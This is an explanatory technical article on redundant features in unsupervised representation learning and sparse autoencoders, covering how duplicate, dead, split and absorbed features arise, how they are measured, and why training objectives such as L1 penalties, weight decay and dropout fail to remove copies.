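# Redundant features in unsupervised representation learning, and objectives that reward diverse, evenly covering features

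## What makes a learned feature redundant, and how is redundancy measured?

Unsupervised representation learning is machine learning that re-describes data without using labels. For example, an unsupervised system trains on photographs alone, whereas a supervised system also receives the answers "cat" or "dog". In *Towards Understanding Sparse Filtering*, Zennaro and Chen (2016) describe the task as learning a function that turns each example, a list of $O$ numbers, into a new list of $L$ numbers. The goal is usually to make a later task easier, such as sorting the photographs with a simple classifier.

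Each of the $L$ numbers comes from one unit of the trained system. A *learned feature* is the function of the input that one unit computes. An *underlying feature* is a property of the data that a learned feature should capture, such as the presence of a cat or of a vertical edge at the left of the image.

This set-up doesn't guarantee that $L$ units learn $L$ different features. Often several units respond to the same pattern while others respond to nothing, so the system learns far fewer distinct features than it has units. People use "redundancy" for both duplicate and unused units, but these are separate faults, and a training objective that fixes one can leave the other unchanged.

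### The activation matrix

Both faults are visible in the activation matrix $A$, which has a row for each learned feature and a column for each example. The entry $A_{ji}$ is how strongly feature $j$ responds to example $i$. In *Sparse Filtering*, Ngiam, Koh and colleagues proposed designing feature learners by specifying the properties this matrix should have, whereas most earlier methods had tried to model the probability distribution behind the data.

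They name three desirable properties. *Population sparsity* concerns the columns: each example activates only a few features, much as a photograph contains only a few of the objects that could have appeared in it. *Lifetime sparsity* concerns the rows: each feature is active on only a few examples, since a feature that is always on cannot help to tell examples apart. *High dispersal* compares the rows with one another. Every feature should have about the same mean squared activation over the $N$ examples,

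$$u_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ji}^2 .$$

Principal component analysis describes data along its directions of greatest variance. It generally fails this last test because its leading components are active on almost every example.

Sparsity itself needs a number. The obvious choice is L0, the count of nonzero entries. Zennaro and Chen object that L0 is impractical because computed values rarely reach exactly zero, and the usual stand-in is L1, the sum of the absolute values. Ngiam and colleagues also connect their work to the Treves-Rolls measure from neuroscience, which for one example and $F$ features is

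$$s = \frac{\left(\sum_j A_{ji}/F\right)^2}{\sum_j A_{ji}^2/F}.$$

When features are simply on or off, this reduces to the fraction of them that are on.

### Four codes for four examples

A dataset of four examples is enough to pull the faults apart. Examples 1 and 2 belong to one concept (two photographs of cats, say) and examples 3 and 4 to another (two of dogs). A system with four on-or-off units could arrive at any of these activation matrices:

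$$
A_{\text{split}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
A_{\text{dup}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

$$
A_{\text{dead}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad
A_{\text{const}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The duplicated code has two cat features and two dog features, and deleting one of each loses no information. The code with two dead features carries the same information, with one active feature per concept, but its two spare features never activate instead of copying the others. In the split code, no feature represents "cat" as a whole; two narrower features each respond to one particular cat photograph. No row copies another, and deleting a row leaves some example with no active feature. Whether splitting counts as waste therefore depends on whether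 the difference between example 1 and example 2 is worth recording, which can't be determined from the matrix. In the constant code, the extreme case of duplication, every feature is active on every example, so none of them distinguishes one example from another.

Of the three properties, the dead-unit code lacks only high dispersal, since its activity per example is low. The constant code has perfect dispersal but neither kind of sparsity, so an even spread of activity is of little use by itself. Ngiam and colleagues argue that population sparsity and high dispersal together are enough to produce lifetime sparsity, and they built a training objective on those two properties. For on-or-off features, this follows from counting: if each of $N$ examples activates $k$ of $F$ features and all features are active equally often, each one fires on $kN/F$ examples.

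A duplicated code can satisfy all three properties even though every feature has a copy. A four-unit example does not look very sparse, because two of the four features are active at once. But with a hundred concepts and two identical features for each, every example activates only 2 of 200 features, each feature fires on one concept in a hundred, and activity is perfectly even.

### Sparse autoencoders

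The same faults matter in a newer setting, where the data are the internal activations of another neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to break a network into parts that a person can understand, but single neurons are poor candidates. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a small language model, describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more underlying features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap somewhat.

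A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the network under study, passes it through a hidden layer that is usually much wider than $x$, and rebuilds $x$ from the few hidden units that are active. The hidden units go by the name of *latents*. An encoder decides how active each latent is, and a decoder adds up their contributions:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j .$$

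ReLU sets negative values to zero. The vector $d_j$ is the *decoder direction* of latent $j$, the thing that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j(x)|,$$

that is, the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$. Left alone, this objective has a loophole: training could shrink every $f_j$ and lengthen every $d_j$ to match, lowering the penalty for free. Bricken and colleagues close it by fixing each decoder direction at length one. The main alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each input, so that L0 is a setting chosen in advance.

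Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. If the latents match underlying features, researchers can monitor a particular feature, or change its value and predict how the network's behaviour will shift. Redundancy makes both harder. For example, someone who switches off one "cat" latent and sees no effect may conclude that the network ignores cats, when a duplicate latent is still supplying the same information.

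All four faults have counterparts here. Duplicate and dead latents look the same as they do in the toy matrices. Feature splitting becomes visible when we compare SAEs of different sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Bricken and colleagues in which one latent for base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits) split into three in a larger SAE, one each for the letters, the digits and encoded ASCII.

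Feature absorption involves decoder directions as well as responses. Suppose the network represents "cat" by a unit vector $w_c$, and example 2 shows a Siamese, which adds a perpendicular unit vector $w_s$. The two activation vectors are then $w_c$ and $w_c + w_s$. A faithful SAE would have a cat latent that fires on both examples and a Siamese latent that fires only on the second. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-latent construction from Chanin and colleagues that also achieves perfect reconstruction. Its cat latent fires only on example 1, and its Siamese latent, whose decoder direction is $w_c + w_s$, supplies both parts on example 2.

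The activation rows for those two latents are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the same as the first two entries of the first two rows of the split code, so an activation matrix alone is not enough to distinguish absorption from splitting. In the absorbed case, one latent still points exactly along "cat" and fires only on cats, so a person looking at its strongest examples would label it a cat detector, even though it does not fire on Siamese cats. Finding this gap requires either the decoder directions or an independent list of which examples contain cats.

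### Similar direction and similar response

Two latents can resemble each other in what they write, meaning their decoder directions, or in when they fire, meaning their rows of the activation matrix. It is tempting to treat these as one property. The standard gauge for both is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

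The latents in the absorbed cat pair have similar decoder directions, with cosine $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, but never fire together. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found a comparable pair in a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the language model Pythia-160M. One latent fires on definite articles and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have cosine 0.74, but they fired 316 and 57 times over the test text, and only 7 times together. To test whether the similar directions also had similar effects on the network, Zhang and Wang added each one to the network's activations at places where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the score of the same chosen output token by similar amounts (0.556 and 0.611 on average), and their overall effects on the output had cosine 0.943.

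Zhang and Wang call this pattern *feature sharding*, in which a single direction is divided among latents that fire in different contexts. The two latents are nearly duplicates in direction, but their responses look like splitting. The intervention test covers only this pair, but their wider analysis found mismatches between direction and response in other pairs too. Among pairs with closely aligned decoder directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, and in another 15.3% one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired.

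The reverse case is easier to construct. If two perpendicular underlying features always occur together in the data and each has its own latent, the two rows of the activation matrix are identical but the decoder directions have cosine 0. Zhang and Wang argue that sparsity tends to remove such pairs, because one latent with direction $d_1 + d_2$ could rebuild the same vector with a lower penalty. The L1 penalty fits this argument, since with unit-length directions it is 2 for two latents at strength 1 and $\sqrt{2}$ for the merged latent. But the difference shrinks as the directions get closer, and it vanishes for exact copies, since one latent at strength 2 has the same penalty as two at strength 1. So L1 discourages latents that fire together only when their directions differ. TopK does discourage exact copies, because each one occupies one of the $k$ places.

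Leask and colleagues report much closer agreement between direction and response. They compared latents across two SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents, both trained on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small. For pairs with decoder cosine above 0.5, direction predicted similarity of activation with a coefficient of determination of 0.87. The two studies probably differ because latents within one SAE compete to explain the same input, while latents in separate SAEs do not. If so, decoder cosine works well for matching latents between SAEs but less well for finding copies within one.

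### Measures of similarity

Most studies measure redundancy on the decoder. Encoder weights seem the natural place to look for when a latent fires, but they also have to suppress interference from overlapping directions, as *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out, so they do not cleanly represent the latent's content. The basic quantity is each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent:

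$$m_j = \max_{k \neq j} \cos(d_j, d_k).$$

To get one number for a whole SAE, *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) takes the share of latents with $m_j > 0.9$. Zhang and Wang give a rate over pairs instead. For $m$ latents and a threshold $\theta$,

$$\text{RedundancyRate}_\theta = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{j<k} \mathbf{1}[\cos(d_j,d_k) \geq \theta].$$

The share of latents with a near neighbour can differ enormously from the share of pairs that are near neighbours. Take an SAE with 16,384 latents in which every latent has exactly one copy. The share of latents with a near neighbour is 100%, although deleting half of them would remove the redundancy. The share of pairs is $1/16{,}383$, or about 0.006%, so a small pair rate in a wide SAE doesn't show that redundancy is low. Zhang and Wang also object to counting all latents equally, because copies among heavily used latents distort an explanation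 far more than copies among rarely used ones. They recommend computing the rate separately for the most active latents.

The choice of threshold is also a judgement. To find a cut-off with some practical meaning, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from the larger GPT-2 SAE into the smaller one, one at a time. Latents with a highest cosine similarity below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. More similar ones tended to damage it, because the enlarged SAE then added the same information twice. This comes close to a working definition of redundancy, but they used a different cut-off, 0.4, for two SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.

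Features can also have high cosine similarity without being redundant. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) states the usual assumption behind SAEs as a bound on overlap, $|d_j \cdot d_k| \leq \varepsilon$ for every pair of distinct unit-length directions, and then relaxes it. For a hierarchy of concepts, the paper requires perpendicular directions only between levels, so the directions for two dog breeds may overlap considerably without either being redundant. Some underlying features are curves or surfaces instead of single directions, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) notes that latents tiling such a shape would have close neighbours. Cosine similarity cannot show whether those neighbours are copies or a reasonable sampling of a continuous quantity.

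An average over all pairs has yet another meaning. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses the mean absolute cosine between decoder directions,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{j<k} |\cos(d_j, d_k)|,$$

for an SAE with $h$ latents. It rises when latents blend several correlated underlying features together, because many latents then share ingredients. In toy models with known features it was lowest when the SAE's L0 matched the true number of active features. A high value may thus point to a badly chosen sparsity level, with no two latents being copies.

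Pairwise cosine can also miss redundancy when a latent is a combination of several others. A latent for "blue square" whose direction is the sum of perpendicular "blue" and "square" directions has cosine 0.71 with each, and a latent built from four equal, perpendicular parts has cosine 0.5 with each part. Neither would reach a threshold of 0.9, even though the other latents could reproduce it completely. Leask and colleagues argue that large SAEs contain many such combinations, including a latent for Einstein that breaks down into latents such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

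Similarity of response has its own measures. One is the ordinary correlation between two rows of the activation matrix. Another is the Jaccard overlap of the sets $S_j$ and $S_k$ of examples on which two latents fire:

$$J(j,k) = \frac{|S_j \cap S_k|}{|S_j \cup S_k|}.$$

For the article and possessive latents above, the Jaccard overlap is $7/366$, or 0.019. Jaccard overlap ignores how strongly the latents fire, and it is small whenever one latent fires on only a small subset of the inputs that activate the other. A "Siamese" latent that fires on one cat in a hundred has an overlap of 0.01 with a "cat" latent that fires on all of them. Correlation fails on the constant code because a constant feature has zero variance, which leaves its correlation with any other feature undefined. A program that replaces undefined values with zero would report the code's four features as independent.

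Effective rank summarises a whole matrix at once. With $\tilde\sigma_i$ as the singular values divided by their sum,

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde\sigma_i \log \tilde\sigma_i\Big),$$

which is roughly the number of independent directions that the matrix uses to an appreciable degree. Pan, Wang and Lei, in *Beyond Sparsity*, include it among their measures of diversity in SAEs. Unlike pairwise cosine it can register a row that is a combination of several others. But on the toy data the duplicated code and the dead-unit code both score exactly 2, so a low value does not reveal which fault produced it. Applied to decoder directions, it also cannot exceed the dimension of the space: 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions score at most 768 even if each one captures a different underlying feature.

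Features can also be redundant in the sense that their descriptions are similar. Pan and colleagues give the example of two latents that were both labeled "words ending in 'ing'". They measure the spread of such labels by turning them into vectors $\tilde V$ and computing $\log\det(\tilde V^{\top}\tilde V + \epsilon I)$, which falls as the labels become more similar. This has some appeal because people ultimately read the descriptions, but descriptions follow the geometry only loosely. Zhang and Wang found a rank correlation of 0.42 between decoder cosine and the similarity of the latents' descriptions, and two latents with distinct roles can easily get the same vague label.

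### Measures of use and coverage

A dead latent never, or almost never, fires, so the number of latents counted as dead depends on how much data the researcher examines. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 10,000 tokens. Researchers therefore often plot the distribution of firing frequencies, also called feature densities, instead of reporting a single count.

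Evenness of use can be condensed into an entropy. Let $p_j = u_j / \sum_k u_k$ be the share of total activity that belongs to feature $j$. Then

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

is largest when all $F$ features do equal work, and $2^H$ gives the equivalent number of equally busy features. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, does a similar job:

$$G = \frac{\sum_j \sum_k |u_j - u_k|}{2F \sum_j u_j}.$$

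It is 0 when all features are used equally and approaches 1 as use concentrates in a single feature. Neither measure detects duplicates, so two identical latents that are used equally score as well as two different ones. Both measures also penalise uneven use even where the underlying features are themselves uneven.

The definition of use also matters, because firing frequency counts weak and strong activations equally. Zhang and Wang prefer *dominance*, the fraction $|f_j(x)|/\sum_k |f_k(x)|$ of total activation that latent $j$ supplies on an input, averaged over inputs. Across the SAEs they examined, the ten most frequently firing latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. If all latents in a dictionary of 4,096 were used equally, any ten would supply 0.24%.

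None of these numbers shows whether the learned features are the right ones. For that one needs a reference set of directions $r_1,\dots,r_R$, either known because the researcher built the data or borrowed from other SAEs. Pan and colleagues define a coverage score as the share of the reference that some latent matches:

$$\text{coverage}_\tau = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos(r_i, d_j) > \tau\Big].$$

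A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct data well and still miss most of the true directions in it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which the data had 3,200 known directions and the SAEs had 3,200 latents. In one setting, two common SAE designs accounted for about 67% of the variance in the data, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

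Coverage does not measure how many latents are surplus, because ten copies of a matched direction score the same as one. If the references come from other SAEs, a high score may only mean that the dictionaries share the same errors. When latents are matched to references instead, copies can even inflate the score, because several latents may be matched to the same reference. One-to-one matching prevents this by giving each reference to at most one latent, usually with the Hungarian algorithm. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares one-to-one matching with free matching, where latents can share a partner, on pairs of SAEs. It finds that latents that do better under free matching do so by pairing with a latent that already had a partner.

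The four toy codes illustrate the blind spots. The values below use rows of the activation matrix in place of decoder directions, and the reference set for coverage is the two concept patterns, $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$.

| Measure | Split | Duplicated | Two dead | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per example | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Features with a copy (cosine above 0.9) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
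| Pairs that are copies | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Highest correlation between two features | −0.33 | 1 | −1 (live pair) | undefined |
| Effective rank | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy of use, in bits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gini coefficient of use | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Concepts matched (cosine above 0.9) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Entropy and the Gini coefficient detect the dead units but give the other three codes perfect scores. The copy counts detect copies but miss dead units. The split code does at least as well as every other code in the table on sparsity, copies, effective rank and evenness of use, yet it matches neither concept. This last result depends on the threshold. Each split feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its concept, so a cut-off of 0.7 would raise the coverage of both the split code and the constant code from 0% to 100%.

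## Why do several units end up learning the same feature?

Units often learn the same feature even though training usually starts each one from different random weights. They all learn from the same data under the same objective, and that objective may contain nothing that discourages duplicates.

### Units that learn independently

The clearest case is a group of units that have no influence on one another. Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, analysed a single linear unit with weight vector $w$ and output $y = w \cdot x$. The unit learns by Hebb's hypothesis from neuroscience, which holds that a connection strengthens when the signals on both sides of it are strong, so each example changes the weights by $\gamma\, y\, x$ for some small learning rate $\gamma$. This makes the weights grow without limit, and Oja therefore rescaled $w$ to length one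 after every step. The length of $w + \gamma y x$ is about $1 + \gamma y^2$ when $\gamma$ is small, so the rescaling amounts to one extra term:

$$\Delta w = \gamma\, y\,(x - y\,w).$$

To find where this rule leads, average it over the data. With $C = E[xx^{\top}]$, the average of $yx$ is $Cw$ and the average of $y^2$ is $w^{\top}Cw$, which gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = Cw - (w^{\top}Cw)\,w.$$

Now write $w$ as a sum $\sum_i \alpha_i e_i$ over the eigenvectors of $C$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2 \geq \dots$. Each coefficient obeys $d\alpha_i/dt = (\lambda_i - w^{\top}Cw)\,\alpha_i$. The subtracted quantity is the same for every $i$, so it drops out of the ratios:

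$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1}\right) = (\lambda_i - \lambda_1)\,\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_1}.$$

Since $\lambda_i < \lambda_1$, every ratio shrinks exponentially and $w$ turns towards $e_1$ or $-e_1$. For data with zero mean, $e_1$ is the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance. The starting weights determine only the sign, so $w$ ends at $e_1$ if its initial component along $e_1$ is positive and at $-e_1$ if it is negative.

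A hundred such units would all converge to the same direction, because the equation for one unit contains no term that depends on another. If the data have variance 4 along one axis and 1 along a second, the ratio of each unit's weight on the second axis to its weight on the first falls as $e^{-3t}$, and by $t = 2$ it is about 0.25% of its starting value. According to lecture notes from MIT, however, when several directions share the largest eigenvalue, the unit settles on a combination of them that depends on where it started.

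Oja's analysis left out connections between units. Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, put the units in a fixed order and had each one learn from what the earlier ones had left unexplained:

$$\Delta w_i = \gamma\, y_i\Big(x - \sum_{k<i} y_k w_k - y_i w_i\Big).$$

The first unit follows Oja's rule unchanged and converges to $e_1$. Once it has converged, the subtraction replaces $C$ with $C - \lambda_1 e_1 e_1^{\top}$ for the second unit, which gives $e_1$ an eigenvalue of zero. In the example above, the variances 4 and 1 become 0 and 1, so $e_2$ is now the direction of greatest variance. Sanger proved that the weights converge with probability one to the leading eigenvectors in order. The units can all train at once, but errors in earlier units carry over to later ones.

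Sanger's image-coding experiment shows the benefit of the subtraction. He divided a photograph into 1,024 blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, trained eight units on two passes through them, and used the units' outputs to store each block in 23 bits instead of 512. Without the subtraction, Oja's rule would have given all eight units the same output, up to sign.

An autoencoder has some of this interaction built in, because the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ subtracts every unit's contribution from the input. Once one unit fully reconstructs a pattern, that pattern leaves no error for the others to reduce. Sanger notes that a linear autoencoder with fewer hidden units than inputs learns to span the same leading eigenvectors as his own rule, although each hidden unit mixes several of them. Hidden units cannot be exact copies at that optimum, because they would then span too few directions to cover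 all the leading eigenvectors.

The L1 penalty of an SAE, by contrast, acts on each latent separately. If a latent contributes little to the reconstruction, the penalty may dominate its training and push it toward encoder weights that keep it inactive. The same weights would keep any other latent inactive, so several latents may learn them. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, an independent attempt to reproduce Bricken and colleagues' work, reports a result that fits this conjecture. More than half of the latents fired on fewer than one input in 10,000, and almost all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions differed. On one input, 95% of the rare latents fired together.

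### The cost of a copy

The shared reconstruction error gives a unit no reason to learn a pattern that another unit already covers. It is much less effective at removing copies that already exist. Take an input $x = 3d$, where $d$ is a unit vector. One latent with decoder direction $d$ and activation 3 rebuilds it perfectly, and so do two latents with the same direction and activation 1.5 each. Any difference in the loss must come from the penalty:

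| Penalty on the activations | One latent at 3 | Two copies at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (number active) | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of square roots | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| L1 (sum) | 3 | 3 |
| Sum of squares | 9 | 4.5 |

In general, sharing an activation equally among $n$ copies multiplies the penalty $\sum_j |f_j|^p$ by $n^{1-p}$. Copies are expensive when $p$ is below 1 and profitable when it is above 1. L1 sits exactly on the boundary. With $a = f_1 + f_2$ as the total activation of the two copies, the SAE loss on this input is

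$$(3-a)^2 + \lambda a,$$

which depends only on the total. The best total is $3 - \lambda/2$ however the copies divide it. Gradient descent therefore has no slope to follow from two active copies to one.

Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, has reported that training on toy data with a reconstruction loss plus an L1 penalty can produce features that point in exactly the same direction. He made this remark informally and without figures, but it agrees with the calculation. He also doubted that the reconstruction term would push directions apart unless it was combined with a penalty whose exponent was between 0 and 1.

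Such a penalty discourages copies that fire together, and so does TopK. But neither discourages copies that fire on different examples. Suppose one copy fires at strength 3 on half of the examples that contain the pattern, and the other fires at strength 3 on the remaining half. Each of these examples then has one active latent, so L0 is 1, L1 is 3, the square-root penalty is 1.73 and TopK uses one place, exactly as with a single latent. All of these penalties are computed on each example separately and then averaged, so they are the same whether one latent covers all the examples or two latents split them.

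For an SAE to arrange such turns, its encoder needs some cue that separates the two halves. Let the inputs be $3d + e$ in one context and $3d - e$ in another, where $e$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $d$. The latents

$$f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d\cdot x + 1.5\,e\cdot x - 1.5), \qquad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d\cdot x - 1.5\,e\cdot x - 1.5)$$

take the values 3 and 0 in the first context, and 0 and 3 in the second. If both decoder directions equal $d$, the reconstruction misses the context component. Training can recover it by tilting the directions towards $3d+e$ and $3d-e$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. With a weaker context component of 0.3 instead of 1, the cosine rises to 0.98.

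Turn-taking will therefore usually produce near copies, and sparsity penalties can even favour them. A less redundant dictionary would have one latent for $d$ and one for each context. It would rebuild the same inputs exactly, but with two active latents instead of one and an L1 of 4 instead of 3.16. The article and possessive latents that Zhang and Wang found look much like what turn-taking would produce.

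A latent that copies another can't represent a pattern that has no latent, a drawback that no penalty in the table measures. This can raise the reconstruction error considerably in a small SAE, but in a very wide one the remaining patterns may be so rare or weak that the loss barely changes. Even when the increase is large, gradient descent may keep the copy, because it moves in small steps and a latent can only change its role if the first step already lowers the loss.

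### Common patterns attract more units

If no unit represents a pattern that appears in a fraction $p$ of the examples with strength $a$, in a direction no other pattern uses, the omission also adds $p\,a^2$ to the average squared error. Sanger makes the same point for linear units, where the variance of an output measures how useful it is for rebuilding the input.

The error from missing a pattern can vary greatly with how common the pattern is. Missing a pattern of strength 3 that appears in 10% of examples adds 0.9 to the average squared error, while missing one of the same strength that appears in 0.1% of examples adds 0.009. Early in training, when the system reconstructs little, the error therefore pulls units a hundred times harder towards the common pattern. Several units can turn towards it before any one of them has learned it well enough to remove the error. The pull then disappears,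 but nothing under L1 separates the units that have already learned the same pattern.

The common pattern is also likely to vary between examples. Suppose its occurrences differ from their average by 0.5 in some perpendicular direction. After one latent has captured the average, an error of $0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.025$ remains, almost three times the loss reduction from capturing the rare pattern. A second latent for a variant of the common pattern can therefore reduce the loss more than a first latent for the rare one. The dictionary then contains near copies of latents for common patterns but lacks latents for some rare ones. The same arithmetic applies when activations lie on a curve and several latents each cover part of it.

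Duplicating common features is sensible for reconstruction but poor for making an inventory of everything the network represents. The argument that frequency causes duplication follows from the form of the loss, but direct evidence for it is limited. Zhang and Wang's pair is consistent with it, since it involves some of the most common words in English, but it is only one example.

### Alignment early in training

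Other studies have tracked the weights of supervised networks during training and found that the weights of different neurons often align before the network has learned much. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) call the tendency of neurons in one layer to form groups with similar outputs *condensation*. It is strongest when the initial weights are very small.

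A short calculation shows why small weights matter. Take a network $f(x) = \sum_k a_k\,\sigma(w_k \cdot x)$ that learns to predict a target $y$, with an activation function such as tanh that has slope 1 at zero. While the weights are tiny, $f(x)$ is close to zero and the error is close to $y$, whatever the individual neurons do. Gradient descent on half the squared error then gives, approximately,

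$$\frac{dw_k}{dt} = a_k\,v, \qquad \frac{da_k}{dt} = w_k\cdot v, \qquad v = E[y\,x].$$

The part of $w_k$ that lies along $v$ grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the length of $v$, while the rest of $w_k$ hardly changes, so every neuron turns towards $v$ or $-v$. The mechanism resembles Oja's because the neurons do not interact as long as their outputs are too small to alter the error, so they all follow the same equation towards the same few directions.

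Other activation functions allow more directions. Experiments suggest that the neurons initially condense to at most $2p$ directions, where the $p$-th derivative is the function's first nonzero derivative at zero. For tanh, $p$ is 1 and the neurons align with one pair of opposite directions, while for $x\tanh(x)$, $p$ is 2 and there are two pairs. The overview by Xu and colleagues also gives a more general argument. Swapping two neurons in a layer doesn't change the network's output, so all the neurons in that layer follow the same equation of motion. If that equation has fewer stable points than there are neurons, some neurons must share a stable point.

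The number of groups grows during training. In one experiment, 100 ReLU neurons learned a target made of four ReLU pieces, and the number of distinct orientations increased as the fit improved. A wide network can therefore start out equivalent to a very narrow one and gain distinct features later. *On the dynamics of three-layer neural networks* (2024) extends the analysis of this early stage from two layers to three.

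Neurons that have aligned do not always separate completely. Suppose a narrow network has reached a point where its gradient is zero, and we replace one neuron with two that have the same input weights as the original and output weights that add up to the original's. The wider network computes the same function, and its gradient is also zero. This is the supervised counterpart of the two SAE copies that share an activation of 3. But the point may be unstable, because a minimum of the narrow network can become a saddle of the wider one, from which small differences between the copies can grow.

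Large initial weights normally prevent condensation, because the network can fit the data while its features hardly move. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, found that weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, restores condensation. They trained 200 ReLU neurons with large initial weights on four data points from a target with two ReLU pieces. By epoch 447 the training loss had reached its minimum, but the neurons still pointed in many directions. Their amplitudes then shrank until roughly epoch 16,000, and by epoch 80,000 the remaining neurons formed two tight groups.

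The analysis tracks how strongly the remaining error correlates with the output of a neuron pointing in each possible direction. The peaks and troughs of this correlation attract the neurons. Under mild conditions, $n$ data points with one-dimensional inputs produce at most $4n$ peaks and troughs at any moment, so with four data points, the 200 neurons were attracted to at most 16 directions.

The penalty helps explain why the neurons align without disappearing. If a ReLU neuron has output weight $a$ and input weights of length $r$, its contribution to the network's output depends on its amplitude $A = |a|\,r$. Weight decay adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}(a^2 + r^2)$ to the loss, which is at least $\lambda A$ for a given $A$. Weight decay thus acts like an L1 penalty on the amplitudes. The minimum penalty is the same for two neurons with the same direction as for one neuron with their combined amplitude,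 so weight decay does not favor merging them.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, goes further and rewards copies. Suppose a unit contributes 3 to the output. If training drops it half of the time and doubles its contribution otherwise, its contribution is either 0 or 6, with a variance of 9. Two copies that contribute 1.5 each and drop out independently have a total variance of 4.5. These variances match the sums of squares in the table above. Xu, Zhang and Zhou report experiments in which dropout produced condensation in tanh networks with 1,000 neurons per hidden layer, even without small initial weights.

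The copies may do no harm in these supervised networks. In the weight-decay experiment, test error fell late in training, as the learned function approached the target. The same study includes a small Transformer trained on a task in which two tokens jointly determine the answer. With weight decay, rows of the first layer's query and key weights aligned, and accuracy on token pairs left out of training was much higher than without weight decay. A network with many copies computes a simpler function than its width suggests, which can help it generalise. But the copies are a problem when each unit is meant to represent something different.

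It is less certain how far this applies to unsupervised systems. For a linear autoencoder with small encoder weights $w_k$ and small decoder vectors $d_k$, the approximation used above gives $dw_k/dt = C d_k$ and $dd_k/dt = C w_k$. Growth is fastest along the eigenvector of $C$ with the largest eigenvalue, so all units first turn towards the first principal component, as they do under Oja's rule. Self-supervised learners have a related problem, dimensional collapse, in which the outputs fill only a few of the available dimensions. But SAEs like those Bricken and colleagues trained keep every decoder vector at length one. If these vectors start in random directions, each encoder first moves in a different direction, which should weaken the alignment between units. None of the condensation experiments described here trained an SAE.

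### Redundancy in the network under study

An SAE can also contain similar latents because the network it describes contains similar features. Researchers have long noticed repeated features in supervised networks. *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Enhancing Diversity in Feature Extraction* (Ayinde, Inanc and Zurada) describes over-sized networks, including the image classifier AlexNet, whose features are often nearly identical or shifted versions of one another.

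Nanda, Speicher and colleagues measured redundancy across a whole layer instead of between pairs of features in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023). They took the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer of ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained a linear classifier on a random subset of them to perform a new task. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten categories, a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy. Different random subsets gave almost the same result, so the accuracy did not depend on a few informative neurons.

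Redundancy depended heavily on the task. On CIFAR10, ResNet50 could lose a random 90% of the layer's neurons and still keep 90% of the full layer's performance. It could lose only 50% on CIFAR100, which has a hundred categories, and 20% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. A neuron that isn't needed to tell ships from frogs may be needed to tell two kinds of flower apart. Even within a single task, removing neurons reduced accuracy mainly on a few categories.

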